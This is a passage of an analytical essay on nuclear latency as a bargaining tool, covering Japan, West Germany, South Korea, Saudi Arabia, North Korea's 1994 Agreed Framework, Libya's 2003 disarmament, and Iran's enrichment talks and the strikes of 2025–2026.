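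The weapons would be American, so the exception would not bring Japan closer to making its own. If it made American protection more convincing, it might reduce Japan's interest in a bomb. But *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (Lu, 2026), a column for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls the exception the easiest first step toward Japan's nuclear ambitions. The column may not match what Chinese officials believe privately, but it shows that a step meant to strengthen the American guarantee can look to a rival like movement toward a Japanese bomb. That perception may make the rival more cautious, but it may also give it a reason to arm.

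### West Germany and the NPT

West Germany started out more restricted. In 1954, as it prepared to join NATO, it promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory. The promise did not rule out sharing control of another country's weapons. In the early 1960s the West German government hoped to do so through a proposed NATO fleet armed with American missiles and crewed by sailors from several countries.

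West Germany's civil nuclear industry gave more weight to its request for a share in NATO's nuclear forces. Volpe explains that West German companies were developing reprocessing because they expected it to be profitable. American officials saw that once a plant was running, the country would soon have enough plutonium for a small arsenal. From 1963, West German leaders appear to have used that prospect to press their request, without saying openly that they would otherwise build their own nuclear weapons.

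The United States refused to share control of its nuclear weapons. West Germany instead got a permanent seat on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where allies exchange information and discuss nuclear plans. Membership let West Germany learn more about American planning and try to influence it, but gave it no power to launch a weapon or veto a launch. Italy, which had used its own nuclear programme to ask for more military aid, also got a permanent seat.

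Bonn did better on a second concern, the future of its nuclear industry. It feared that the NPT would burden its companies and expose their secrets to foreign inspectors. The final treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy. The IAEA later agreed to rely partly on inspections by Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency. West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969 and ratified it in 1975, after the inspection agreement was in place.

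It is unclear how much of this West Germany won by being able to build a bomb. Washington wanted West Germany to sign the treaty, which gave Bonn some influence over the terms. But the Soviet Union was determined to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons, and the United States could not have both a shared nuclear force and a treaty that Moscow would accept. Washington could concede consultation to Bonn without losing the agreement with Moscow. An ally's leverage may therefore depend on what else its protector is negotiating at the time.

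### South Korea's attempt to buy a plant

The Nixon administration withdrew one of the two American divisions in South Korea in 1971, which gave the country's president, Park Chung-hee, an urgent reason to want more from the United States. Park started a small weapons programme and tried to buy a reprocessing plant from Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles, the French company that had helped to design Tokai.

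American officials told Seoul that the purchase put the alliance at risk, and they raised doubts about loans for South Korea's power reactors. Seoul cancelled the contract in early 1976. Volpe concludes that without a working plant, Park lacked the leverage to obtain major changes to the alliance.

About twenty months later, the United States allowed Japan to start operating a plant supplied by the same company. Park had a weapons programme, and Washington had good reason to distrust his stated civilian purpose. Japan had also finished its plant, while South Korea had only a contract it could cancel. NPT membership does not explain the different treatment, since South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, a year before Japan.

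South Korea was also far more exposed to a break with its protector, because it faced a hostile army across a land border and would have needed years to build a bomb. Its attempt to strengthen the alliance by seeking a bomb led the United States to threaten to end the alliance. If Washington had carried out that threat, South Korea would have gone years without American protection or a bomb of its own.

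### Seoul asks again

By 2023 South Korea was a much stronger country, with an advanced nuclear industry and missiles that could carry a warhead, but its agreements with the United States had kept it from doing more than small experiments with enrichment and reprocessing. That January, President Yoon Suk-yeol suggested that the country might need its own nuclear weapons because of North Korea's growing arsenal, though he said it would rely on American protection for the time being.

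Three months later, the two governments issued the Washington Declaration. The United States promised stronger support and created a Nuclear Consultative Group to discuss nuclear matters regularly, while South Korea reaffirmed that it would stay non-nuclear. *Limited Leverage* (Panda and Volpe, 2024) describes this as a two-way exchange of assurances. The arrangement resembles what West Germany got in the 1960s. Some in Seoul considered it a consolation prize. In Volpe's view, South Korea had enough technology for others to take Yoon's remark seriously but too little to win a major change in the alliance.

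South Korea made its next gains under Lee Jae Myung, who became president after Yoon's removal from office and was not asking for a bomb. Lee met President Trump in October 2025. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) records American support for "the process that will lead to" South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses, and American approval for South Korea to build nuclear-powered attack submarines.

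Washington had refused such requests until then, as Davenport (2025) explains in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*. A 2015 nuclear agreement only created a commission to look for acceptable options, and it capped any enrichment at 20%. Near the end of the Biden administration, the US Energy Department listed South Korea as a "sensitive country", a term for states that pose a proliferation risk.

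The White House document suggests that South Korea's offers of investment and military spending changed American policy. South Korea promised $350 billion of investment, including $150 billion in shipbuilding, and said it would buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030. It also planned to raise defence spending to 3.5% of its economic output. Memories of Yoon's remark and the continuing public debate about a bomb may also have helped, but a threat to build nuclear weapons would have been an awkward way to ask for enrichment. Lee Hyo-jin (2026), in *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*, reports a warning from the former American official Eliot Kang that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the submarine negotiations.

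Progress since the summit has been slow. Park Ji-won's *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (2026) reports that formal talks on carrying out the agreement began on 2 June 2026. The two sides planned another round in July but had still not set a date late that month, when the US government was occupied with the conflict in the Middle East. Prokerala's *South Korean FM urges faster progress in talks with Rubio* (2026) reports that South Korea's foreign minister asked his American counterpart to speed up the talks. Trump and Lee discussed submarines, enrichment and reprocessing again at the United Nations in September, according to Sabah's *Güney Kore ve ABD’den kritik görüşme* (2026).

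In early November South Korea's arms procurement agency approved a plan to start the submarine project in 2027 and deploy the first boat in the late 2030s. Seoul still had no agreement on fuel, according to Bahk (2026), in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*. The existing nuclear agreement forbids military use of American-supplied material, so Seoul is seeking a separate military arrangement like the one Australia has with the United States and Britain. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and South Korean analysts expected them to examine the transfer more closely.

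A submarine that runs on imported fuel would add little to South Korea's latency, because the country wouldn't need to enrich uranium for it. The navy chief has said that the fuel would be below 20% enrichment. A domestic enrichment plant would add much more, even if it made only power-reactor fuel, because it would give the country the capability that Park tried to buy and Yoon lacked. North Korea has already accused the United States of helping South Korea become a "quasi-nuclear weapons state".

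### Spain, Poland and Saudi Arabia

Spain tried a more direct approach in 1973, when it was outside NATO. Its government showed Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, a study concluding that Spain could build a bomb quickly with the technology it had. Fuhrmann reads this as a demand for more protection. The claim had some basis, because Spain had some experience of reprocessing. But Spain did not join NATO until 1982, which is too long afterward to credit the study.

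Donald Tusk raised the idea of Polish nuclear weapons in 2025. Poland is already in NATO but wants to be more certain that its allies would fight for it. It has only plans for power reactors, so its technical position is weaker than Spain's was. Fuhrmann thinks Germany and the Netherlands are the non-nuclear NATO members best placed to use latency, because they have large enrichment plants and nobody suspects them of racing for a bomb.

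Saudi Arabia has shown that a country with almost no nuclear technology can still raise the subject in a negotiation. In 2015 it promised to match Iran's enrichment capability while seeking a defence treaty and conventional weapons from the United States. In September 2023, during talks on establishing relations with Israel, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran got a bomb, his country would "have to get one".

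Volpe doubts that this threat did much. To carry it out, Saudi Arabia might have to give up its American nuclear suppliers and risk conflict with Iran and perhaps Israel. Its real bargaining power came from oil, arms purchases, possible closer ties with China and American hopes for a Saudi agreement with Israel. According to press reports he cites, these may have persuaded the Biden administration to consider supporting enrichment on Saudi soil before the Hamas attack of October 2023 interrupted the talks. Saudi Arabia, like South Korea two years later, was using other assets to get latency. Volpe warns that if it succeeded, it could use its enrichment plant to demand further concessions.

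### If the protector stops objecting

This leverage depends on the protector not wanting its ally to have a bomb. In the earlier worked example, the most a target would give was proportional to *D*, its loss from a bomb, so a target with no loss would give nothing. If a new American president thought an ally's bomb only a fifth as harmful as the previous president did, the most Washington would give would fall by four-fifths, even with no change in the ally's plants.

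Donald Trump has in the past endorsed the idea of Japan having its own nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann writes that if this became American policy, deterrence by proliferation would "completely lose its bite". An ally that threatened to build a bomb unless it was protected could even end up worse off, because a president who wants to bring troops home might withdraw them and let it build one. The ally would then have to pay for an arsenal it may never have wanted, and it would be in danger while it built one.

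American policy has not gone that far. The 2025 agreement with South Korea reaffirms the promise to defend it with American nuclear weapons and supports only peaceful enrichment and reprocessing. Congress can also resist when a president doesn't, so an ally with little leverage over the president may still have some over Congress. But while Congress can block a fuel agreement, it has less power to send troops or make a guarantee convincing.

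Even if Japan lost its leverage over the United States, it could still worry China, which would have as much reason as ever to dislike a Japanese bomb. Fuhrmann suggests that Japan's prospects may already be better with its rivals than with its protector. But China has no alliance to offer in return for restraint, so the most Japan could expect from it is caution.

If Washington accepts allied enrichment plants but still opposes allied bombs, its allies move closer to a bomb and it still has a reason to offer them concessions to stop. It would lose that reason if it accepted the bombs too. Volpe warned in 2024 that spreading enrichment technology would leave the United States with far less bargaining power over its allies. South Korea has not built an enrichment plant, but if it does, a future president could repeat Yoon's hint much more credibly.

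## Programmes traded away: North Korea and Libya

North Korea and Libya bargained with the United States as enemies rather than allies, and both traded nuclear work for concessions. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme but kept the plants, and the freeze lasted until 2002. Libya gave up its centrifuge programme in 2003. In 2011, American and allied aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

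### The crisis of 1993 and 1994

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 under Soviet pressure, but it did not accept full inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found inconsistencies in its account of its plutonium work. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two storage sites at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, and the next month North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision in June, when talks with the United States began.

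The talks had not settled the matter by spring 1994, when North Korean technicians began unloading used fuel from the Yongbyon reactor without inspectors present. *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* (Pollack 2003) describes how the Clinton administration planned an air strike on the complex, although senior officials assumed it would start a full-scale war. In June, former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, where North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, offered to freeze the programme in return for new negotiations.

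North Korea may already have had a bomb by then. In 1993 the CIA concluded that it had produced enough plutonium for at least one weapon and possibly two. The 50-50 estimate that Fuhrmann cites was about whether North Korea had turned that plutonium into weapons. Officials later blurred this distinction. According to an unclassified estimate from 2001, the intelligence agencies had judged in the mid-1990s that the weapons existed. In January 2003 the CIA again said only that North Korea probably had enough plutonium.

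Much of the uncertainty came from a 70-day reactor shutdown in 1989, when American intelligence believes North Korea secretly removed fuel and separated the plutonium. The Nautilus Institute's *NDRC Nuclear Notebook* gives estimates ranging from 6 to 24 kilograms, or roughly one to three bombs' worth. Such doubt might deter an attack, but American officials seem to have been cautious mainly because of the war they expected, which North Korea could have fought without a nuclear weapon.

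### What the two sides promised

The United States and North Korea signed the *Agreed Framework Between the United States of America and the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1994) that October. They divided it into stages, much as Volpe recommends for enemies.

| Stage | The United States and its partners | North Korea | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First months | Start oil deliveries and ease trade restrictions | Freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring | North Korea froze the plants promptly |
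| Until the first new reactor was complete | Supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year | Maintain the freeze and store its used fuel safely | Lasted until December 2002 |
| With much of the reactor project built | Deliver the key nuclear components | Account fully for its past plutonium work beforehand, then send the used fuel abroad | Never reached |
| Completion, planned for 2003 | Hand over two light-water reactors | Finish dismantling its old reactors and related plants | Never reached |

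Light-water reactors are less convenient for making weapons material than the graphite reactors North Korea was building. The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons. North Korea promised to stay in the NPT and to carry out a 1992 agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment and reprocessing in both countries.

American officials worried most about two larger reactors that North Korea had not finished. Pollack reports that together they could have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for more than forty weapons. Stopping them cost the United States little. In 1997 the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* put the American contribution at about $30 million a year. The replacement reactors would cost an estimated $5 billion to $6 billion, and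 Washington expected South Korea and Japan to pay most of it.

The reactor project soon fell behind schedule. Republicans who disliked the agreement won control of Congress a few weeks after it was signed, and South Korea's president complained that Washington had neglected his country's interests. The negotiators had hoped for a supply contract within six months, but it took fourteen. Builders were pouring concrete for the first reactor in August 2002, the year before the whole project was supposed to be finished.

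North Korea complained bitterly about the delays in building the reactors, but it also benefited from them. Its obligation to explain its past plutonium work depended on progress with the reactors, so slow construction postponed the disclosures it least wanted to make. North Korea also blocked American plans to open a liaison office in Pyongyang.

Meanwhile, North Korea also asked for a billion dollars a year to stop exporting missiles, and for payment before letting Americans visit a suspicious underground site at Kumchang-ri. American negotiators refused to pay cash, but they greatly increased food aid after the visit. The inspectors found no nuclear activity there, so North Korea had apparently gained food aid from suspicion alone.

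### How the agreement ended

In the summer of 2002, American intelligence concluded that North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment. James Kelly, a senior State Department official, confronted the North Koreans in Pyongyang that October. *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Kerr, 2002) reports that, by Kelly's account, a vice-minister admitted to the work.

KEDO, the international consortium responsible for the oil and reactors, suspended oil shipments from December. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT and restarted its reactor. KEDO halted construction at the end of 2003 and cancelled the project in May 2006. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test that October.

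North Korea's enrichment work broke the 1992 agreement it had promised to carry out, but it is less clear how far that work had gone by 2002. KPBS's *Questions Arise over 2002 CIA Report on N. Korea* (2007) reports that Joseph DeTrani, an intelligence official, told senators that the United States was no longer as sure about the programme. In 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a centrifuge plant, which confirmed its interest in enrichment but did not establish what it had in 2002.

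Washington had also moved away from its own promises. The Bush administration called North Korea part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002, and press reports in March revealed that American planners had considered using nuclear weapons in a Korean war. Pollack thinks that by then neither government saw much reason to save the agreement.

By cutting off the oil to punish North Korea for its enrichment programme, Washington gave it an excuse to resume plutonium production, which was a faster route to a bomb. The CIA thought the enrichment plant was at least three years from operating, but North Korea still had about 8,000 used fuel rods from which it could extract plutonium much sooner. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Squassoni, 2003) cites a CIA estimate that North Korea could make five or six more weapons by mid-2003.

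### Was the plutonium a bargaining chip?

North Korea apparently secretly removed the fuel from its Yongbyon reactor in 1989, several years before it demanded anything for stopping. A government that wanted only a bargaining chip would have had reason to let Washington know. The reactor was also a poor source of electricity, since the site had no power grid to connect it to. And North Korea looked for a second route to a bomb while it was receiving compensation for keeping the first one frozen. This suggests that it wanted nuclear weapons from the start.

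But North Korea also stopped making plutonium for eight years and left its used fuel under inspection. If it had finished its larger reactors, it could have built a substantial arsenal in that time. Economic collapse and a famine that may have killed more than two million people might have delayed the larger ones anyway, but the existing reactor was already running. The country's leaders seem to have valued what they could get for the freeze more than the plutonium they could have made during it.

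North Korea most likely began the programme to obtain a bomb, or at least the option of one, and turned it into a bargaining chip after inspectors exposed its false accounts in 1992. It may never have settled on one purpose, and the 1994 agreement did not force it to choose, because it kept its plants, fuel and scientists while it received the oil. Pollack suggests that in 2002 some North Korean officials may have hoped to trade the restarted programme for a new deal, while others may have concluded that the country needed nuclear weapons to survive. He found too little evidence to say which view prevailed.

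### How far Libya had got

Gaddafi wanted a bomb soon after he took power in 1969, and at first he tried to buy one. Libyan representatives approached China, Pakistan and India during the 1970s, and all three refused. Libya then spent years looking for reactors and other equipment, but it had too few trained people to use much of what it bought.

Libya's most serious nuclear effort depended on A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology on the black market. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Libya received twenty assembled centrifuges of an older type and parts for another two hundred in 1997. It had successfully tested a single machine by October 2000 and began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 centrifuges. The IAEA reported that none of the cascades was complete when Libya moved the equipment in April 2002.

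Libya also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced design. Large quantities of parts began arriving in December 2002, but they never included the rotating parts, without which a centrifuge is useless. Libya had bomb-design documents, though inspectors found no sign that anyone had worked on a weapon. It had produced no enriched uranium.

Pauly (2025) says in *They Will Laugh at Us*, the Libya chapter of his book *The Art of Coercion*, that the nine-machine cascade was running. Even if he is right, Libya was nowhere near able to make enough material for a bomb. Volpe's theory requires a working plant, so Libya is an odd example of successful bargaining under that theory.

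Libyan leaders may have thought the programme they were trading away was more advanced than it was. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006 and describes their views in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the head of the programme, Matuq Matuq, both told her that the programme had been five years from the nuclear weapons threshold, which she considers unrealistic. Other officials told her that there had not been much of a programme and that Libya had got a great deal for it.

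### The deal of December 2003

Saif al-Islam contacted British intelligence early in 2003, and talks with Britain and the United States began in March, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. The Libyans asked for a non-aggression pact and other guarantees, but the Americans and British told them to disarm first. Gaddafi feared that an admission would be used against him, telling his foreign minister, "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD."

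The talks made little progress until October, when American and British agents stopped a ship, the *BBC China*, and found centrifuge equipment bound for Libya. They kept the seizure secret and took their evidence to Libya's intelligence chief. Within two weeks Libya let in a technical team, but its officials still insisted that they had wanted only nuclear power. In November the CIA played them a recording of Khan and Matuq discussing the programme. During the team's second visit, in December, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted weapons and handed over the warhead designs.

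The announcement nearly fell through when American troops captured Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi hesitated. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, telephoned him to promise that Britain and the United States would respond positively if he was open about the programme. Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

In 2003, Libya received little more than public praise and promises of better relations. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004, restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006 and soon afterwards removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Libya never got the security guarantee it wanted from Washington, but in June 2006 Britain and Libya signed a joint letter promising not to use force against each other.

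By September 2004 Libya had let the United States and its partners remove everything it had bought from Khan, so it could no longer threaten to restart the programme if the benefits were slow to arrive. Even before the 2011 uprising and NATO intervention, many of the officials Braut-Hegghammer interviewed felt cheated because they had expected a broader economic recovery and more respect abroad.

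### Why Gaddafi agreed

American leaders credited the Iraq war with Libya's decision to give up its programme. Vice President Dick Cheney often pointed out in his 2004 campaign speeches that Libya announced the decision five days after Saddam's capture. But Libya had offered to discuss its programme in the early 1990s and had returned to the subject in secret talks in 1999. It had also revealed nearly everything before Saddam was captured, and the capture made Gaddafi less willing to go ahead.

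Gaddafi was certainly worried. Libya's foreign minister later recalled that in 2001 President Bush warned Libya, through Algeria's president, to get rid of its weapons or see them destroyed. *The Libyan Debate* (2017) finds that the Bush administration made no explicit threat and set no deadline. The two accounts conflict unless that finding leaves out private messages relayed by other governments. Yet Libya paid Khan for a complete enrichment plant after the September 2001 attacks, when the danger must have seemed greater, so fear alone evidently did not make Gaddafi give up the programme.

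Sanctions explain more clearly what Gaddafi wanted. Libya's oil industry badly needed foreign investment, and in 2003 the country produced half as much oil as at its 1970s peak. The United Nations had suspended its sanctions in 1999, after Libya handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, but American sanctions tied to Libya's weapons programmes remained. Ray Takeyh, writing for the Center for American Progress, attributed the decision to give up the programmes to containment, sanctions and diplomacy rather than the Iraq war. But sanctions had hurt Libya for years, so they don't explain why it settled in December 2003.

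The programme's weakness made it easier to give up, whatever Libya's leaders believed. But Libya was still spending heavily on it. Pauly puts the price of the plant it ordered from Khan at $100 million to $200 million, and a government that considered the programme worthless is unlikely to have paid that much.

Pauly argues that Gaddafi believed the threats long before he believed the promises. He needed to know that admitting to a weapons programme would not give the United States a reason to attack. Washington helped by keeping the seizure of the *BBC China* secret when it could have announced it, and Saif al-Islam later said that this discretion had reassured his father.

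This fits the pattern of the talks, in which the Libyans repeatedly admitted what the other side had just shown it knew. But Gaddafi also learned from the same evidence that he had been caught and that his supply line was broken, which would have made the programme less useful even if he trusted nobody. Libya probably entered the talks to end sanctions, and exposure probably explains the timing of its concessions. The effect of reassurance is harder to judge, because Washington delivered it together with the proof.

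### What Gaddafi's fall cost him

Libyans rose against Gaddafi in February 2011, and the United States, Britain and France began bombing his forces in March. Rebels killed him in October. His son Saif al-Islam told Braut-Hegghammer that one of Gaddafi's hardest considerations in 2003 was that disarming might make it easier for Western powers to support a popular uprising.

Braut-Hegghammer writes in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016) that other states would have been much more reluctant to bomb a nuclear-armed Libya. But Gaddafi traded away a failing programme, which probably would not have given him a bomb by 2011. Keeping it would have left American sanctions in place and might have brought an attack sooner. He probably lost less protection by disarming than people later assumed.

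Gaddafi's experience still gives other governments good reason to distrust promises made to states that disarm. Britain broke its written promise of 2006, and Pauly thinks the United States broke its assurance too. When President Obama's advisers debated intervening in Libya, they focused on the danger to civilians and hardly mentioned the 2003 deal. Obama recalled that a few younger staff members worried about how intervention would affect countries such as Iran. So the promise failed partly because new officials, facing a different emergency, were not thinking about it, which is hard for a disarming state to guard against.

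### Did anyone change course because of Libya?

On 22 March 2011, days after the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's Foreign Ministry said that the United States had used promises of security to disarm Libya and then attacked it. "Peace can be preserved only when one builds up one's own strength," the ministry added (statement reproduced in Griswold, 2011, *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*). After North Korea's nuclear test in February 2013, its state news agency warned of the "tragic consequences" for countries that abandoned their programmes halfway. It named Iraq and Libya in a similar warning in 2016.

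Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, made much the same argument in March 2011. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya’s Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* quotes him complaining that Gaddafi had loaded his equipment onto a ship and handed it to the West in return for incentives, which Khamenei compared to "giving a child candy or chocolate".

These statements show that both governments found Libya useful for defending their policies, but they are weak evidence that Libya changed those policies. North Korea had rejected the "Libya model" and tested a bomb in 2006, as the Council on Foreign Relations (2011) noted. It had also made the same argument before Gaddafi fell, claiming that disarming would only prepare the way for an American attack, in a statement issued on an anniversary of the invasion of Iraq and summarised in OODA Loop's *N. Korea*. Iran was already expanding its programme when,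 according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's Khamenei*, Khamenei presented Libya as proof that Iran had been right to continue.

Both countries also kept negotiating. In February 2012, four months after Gaddafi's death, North Korea announced a moratorium on enrichment at Yongbyon and on long-range missile tests, and agreed to let inspectors return. The deal collapsed when North Korea launched a rocket that April. In 2018 it objected angrily when US national security adviser John Bolton recommended Libya as a model, but Kim Jong Un still met President Trump that June.

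Khamenei scorned Gaddafi's bargain but still approved limits on Iran's own programme in 2013 and 2015. In March 2015, according to The Iran Primer's *Khamenei on Nowruz*, he insisted that any agreement include sanctions relief. Libya's experience may have made Iran and North Korea less willing to dismantle everything before receiving benefits. But North Korea had kept its plants under the 1994 deal, and Iran was refusing to give up enrichment well before 2011. To show that Gaddafi's fate made a difference, historians would need records of leaders citing Libya as their reason for rejecting terms they had previously been prepared to accept.

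## Leverage that did not prevent attack: Iran from 2003 to 2026

Unlike Libya, Iran kept its enrichment plants, and unlike North Korea, it has never built a bomb, as far as outsiders know. For more than twenty years its leaders bargained over the plants with Europe and the United States, and some of them also expected the plants to protect the country. Iran won relief from the main nuclear sanctions in 2016, but the plants did not prevent attack. Israel and the United States bombed the plants in June 2025, and in February 2026 the two countries killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day of a larger war.

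### The talks of 2003 to 2005

An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. Iran then had little more than a pilot line of 164 centrifuges, and within months American troops had occupied neighbouring Iraq. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept closer inspections, and in November 2004 it accepted a broader suspension. American intelligence later concluded that Iran had also halted secret work on weapon design in autumn 2003.

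Iran got modest benefits. The Europeans kept its case away from the UN Security Council and opened talks on trade and technology. In March 2005 the United States dropped its objection to Iran's application to join the World Trade Organization.

The talks failed because the two sides disagreed over whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. Iran offered that spring to start with about 3,000 centrifuges under inspection, but the Europeans, backed by Washington, wanted a lasting halt. In August Iran rejected their offer and restarted a plant at Isfahan that turns uranium into gas for centrifuges. Volpe classes the episode as an impasse. Iran had hidden its enrichment work for about 18 years, which made its promises hard to believe. Its chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, made things worse by telling an Iranian audience that Iran had installed equipment at Isfahan during the talks.

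Some Iranian leaders already saw the plants as a form of defence. Fuhrmann quotes the former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, who said in 2005 that once Iran had mastered the fuel cycle, "to dare to attack Iran would be foolhardy". Two years later Mohammad Hossein Adeli, a former ambassador to Britain, said that Iran would like to have the technology "and that is enough for deterrence".

### The 2015 deal

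By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, was enriching some uranium to 20%, and had a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. American and European sanctions had cut its oil exports by about half. In November 2013, an interim agreement froze the most worrying work in return for a few billion dollars of sanctions relief. In July 2015 Iran signed the full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

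Iran agreed to run no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type for ten years. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, hold no more than 300 kilograms of that enriched uranium and do no enrichment at Fordow. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. Inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow daily on request, and they monitored the centrifuges Iran had put into storage, as the IAEA (2025) recounts in its last quarterly report before the bombing.

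In January 2016 the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted most of their nuclear sanctions on Iran. Iran regained access to tens of billions of dollars held abroad, and its oil exports roughly doubled within about a year. It also won the dispute over centrifuges on which the earlier talks had failed. Iran had a pilot line in 2005 when it asked for 3,000 centrifuges and was offered none, but by 2015 it had installed 19,000, and the other governments agreed to let it keep 5,060 running.

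This seems to support Fuhrmann's view that more capability helps. But Iran had to give up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and nearly all of its enriched uranium, after years of sanctions had badly damaged its economy. Volpe would expect a late deal like this, with heavy concessions. The Obama administration had also dropped its predecessor's demand for no enrichment, partly because Iran's progress had helped make that demand unrealistic, though nobody can say how much the progress contributed.

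The deal had weak political support in Washington. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* attributes the deal's failure to win lasting domestic support to its expiry dates and generous sanctions relief. President Obama never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, so his successor could withdraw from it on his own.

### The American exit and the climb to 60%

President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. The IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was staying within the limits.

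Iran stayed within the nuclear deal's limits for another year, while European governments tried and mostly failed to make up for the lost trade. From May 2019 it exceeded the limits one at a time, usually announcing each step in advance and saying it would reverse course if the sanctions were lifted. It went much further in 2021, when it began enriching to 20% in January, cut back inspections in February, and began enriching to 60% in April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

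An analysis in War on the Rocks suggests that Iran built up its highly enriched uranium to gain leverage over the United States, and did not necessarily intend to build a bomb right away. The public, reversible steps of 2019 fit that explanation well. If leverage was the aim, though, Iran gained little from it. Talks to restore the deal failed in 2022. In 2023 the United States allowed $6 billion of Iranian oil money to move from South Korea to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange, and around then Iran slowed its production of 60% uranium. The United States treated the transfer and the slowdown as separate matters, and it blocked the money again after Hamas attacked Israel that October.

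Iran's stock then grew quickly, according to the IAEA's quarterly reports.

| Date | Uranium enriched up to 60% |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2024 | 182.3 kg |
| 8 February 2025 | 274.8 kg |
| 17 May 2025 | 408.6 kg |
| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 kg, partly estimated |

The 17 May figure comes from the last regular inspection report before the attacks. The agency calculated the June figure afterwards. Euronews (2025) reports that the agency used information from Iran, inspections between 17 May and 12 June, and an estimate based on how the plants had been running. At 41.7 kilograms per "significant quantity", Iran had enough uranium for nine bombs in May and ten by the time Israel attacked.

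### From the first exchanges to the June 2025 attack

Israel and Iran attacked each other's territory openly for the first time in April 2024, and again that October. Israel's strikes on 26 October hit air defences and missile factories but not the enrichment plants. President Biden had publicly opposed an attack on those plants. That year, several Iranian officials warned that Iran might reconsider its policy of not building nuclear weapons if Israel threatened its nuclear sites or its survival.

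In early 2025 Trump proposed a new agreement and threatened to bomb Iran if it refused. The two governments held five rounds of talks, mostly through Omani mediators. The United States moved towards demanding an end to all enrichment, which Fuhrmann had said in April was "probably a non-starter in Tehran". The two governments had scheduled a sixth round for 15 June.

On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and Iran replied that it had built another enrichment plant. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) places this plant in the Isfahan complex and reports that inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked. Israel began bombing on 13 June, hitting the plants and killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June with bombs designed to reach deeply buried targets. Iran fired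 missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June.

The IAEA (2025) lists Fordow, two enrichment plants at Natanz and several uranium-processing plants among the damaged sites. It is much less clear what happened to the uranium. *Nuclear Ambiguity at a Decision Point* (2025), from the Israeli research institute INSS, could not establish whether Iran had moved it to hidden sites before the strikes or left it in the facilities that were hit. A senior Israeli official told *The New York Times* that some had survived under the rubble and that "nothing was moved". He was confident that Israel would detect any attempt to dig it out and would attack again in response.

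### The war of 2026 and the June memorandum

As far as anyone has shown, Iran did not build a bomb in the following months, but it did start repairs. Satellite photographs from January 2026 show new roofs over damaged buildings at Natanz and Isfahan. Iran was also rebuilding its missile force, which worried Israel at least as much. In the same month, millions of Iranians joined protests against their government. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, many people in Washington and Israel concluded that the Islamic Republic was close to collapse and that a push would bring it down.

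On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran together and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the region. Within days it claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that the strait carried about 20% of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas before the war. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him and called for the strait to stay closed. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records another attack on Natanz on 21 March, a ceasefire on 8 April, and an American naval blockade announced four days later.

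By early June negotiators were discussing the nuclear programme in some detail. i24NEWS's *US and Iran zero in on four nuclear issues* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, gives both sides' positions.

| Issue | United States | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending enrichment | At least 20 years | 10 years |
| Diluting about 11 tons of enriched uranium | American role in handling it | Americans only as observers |
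| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan | Dismantle all three | Keep one open |
| Inspections anywhere at short notice | Required | Apparently not agreed |

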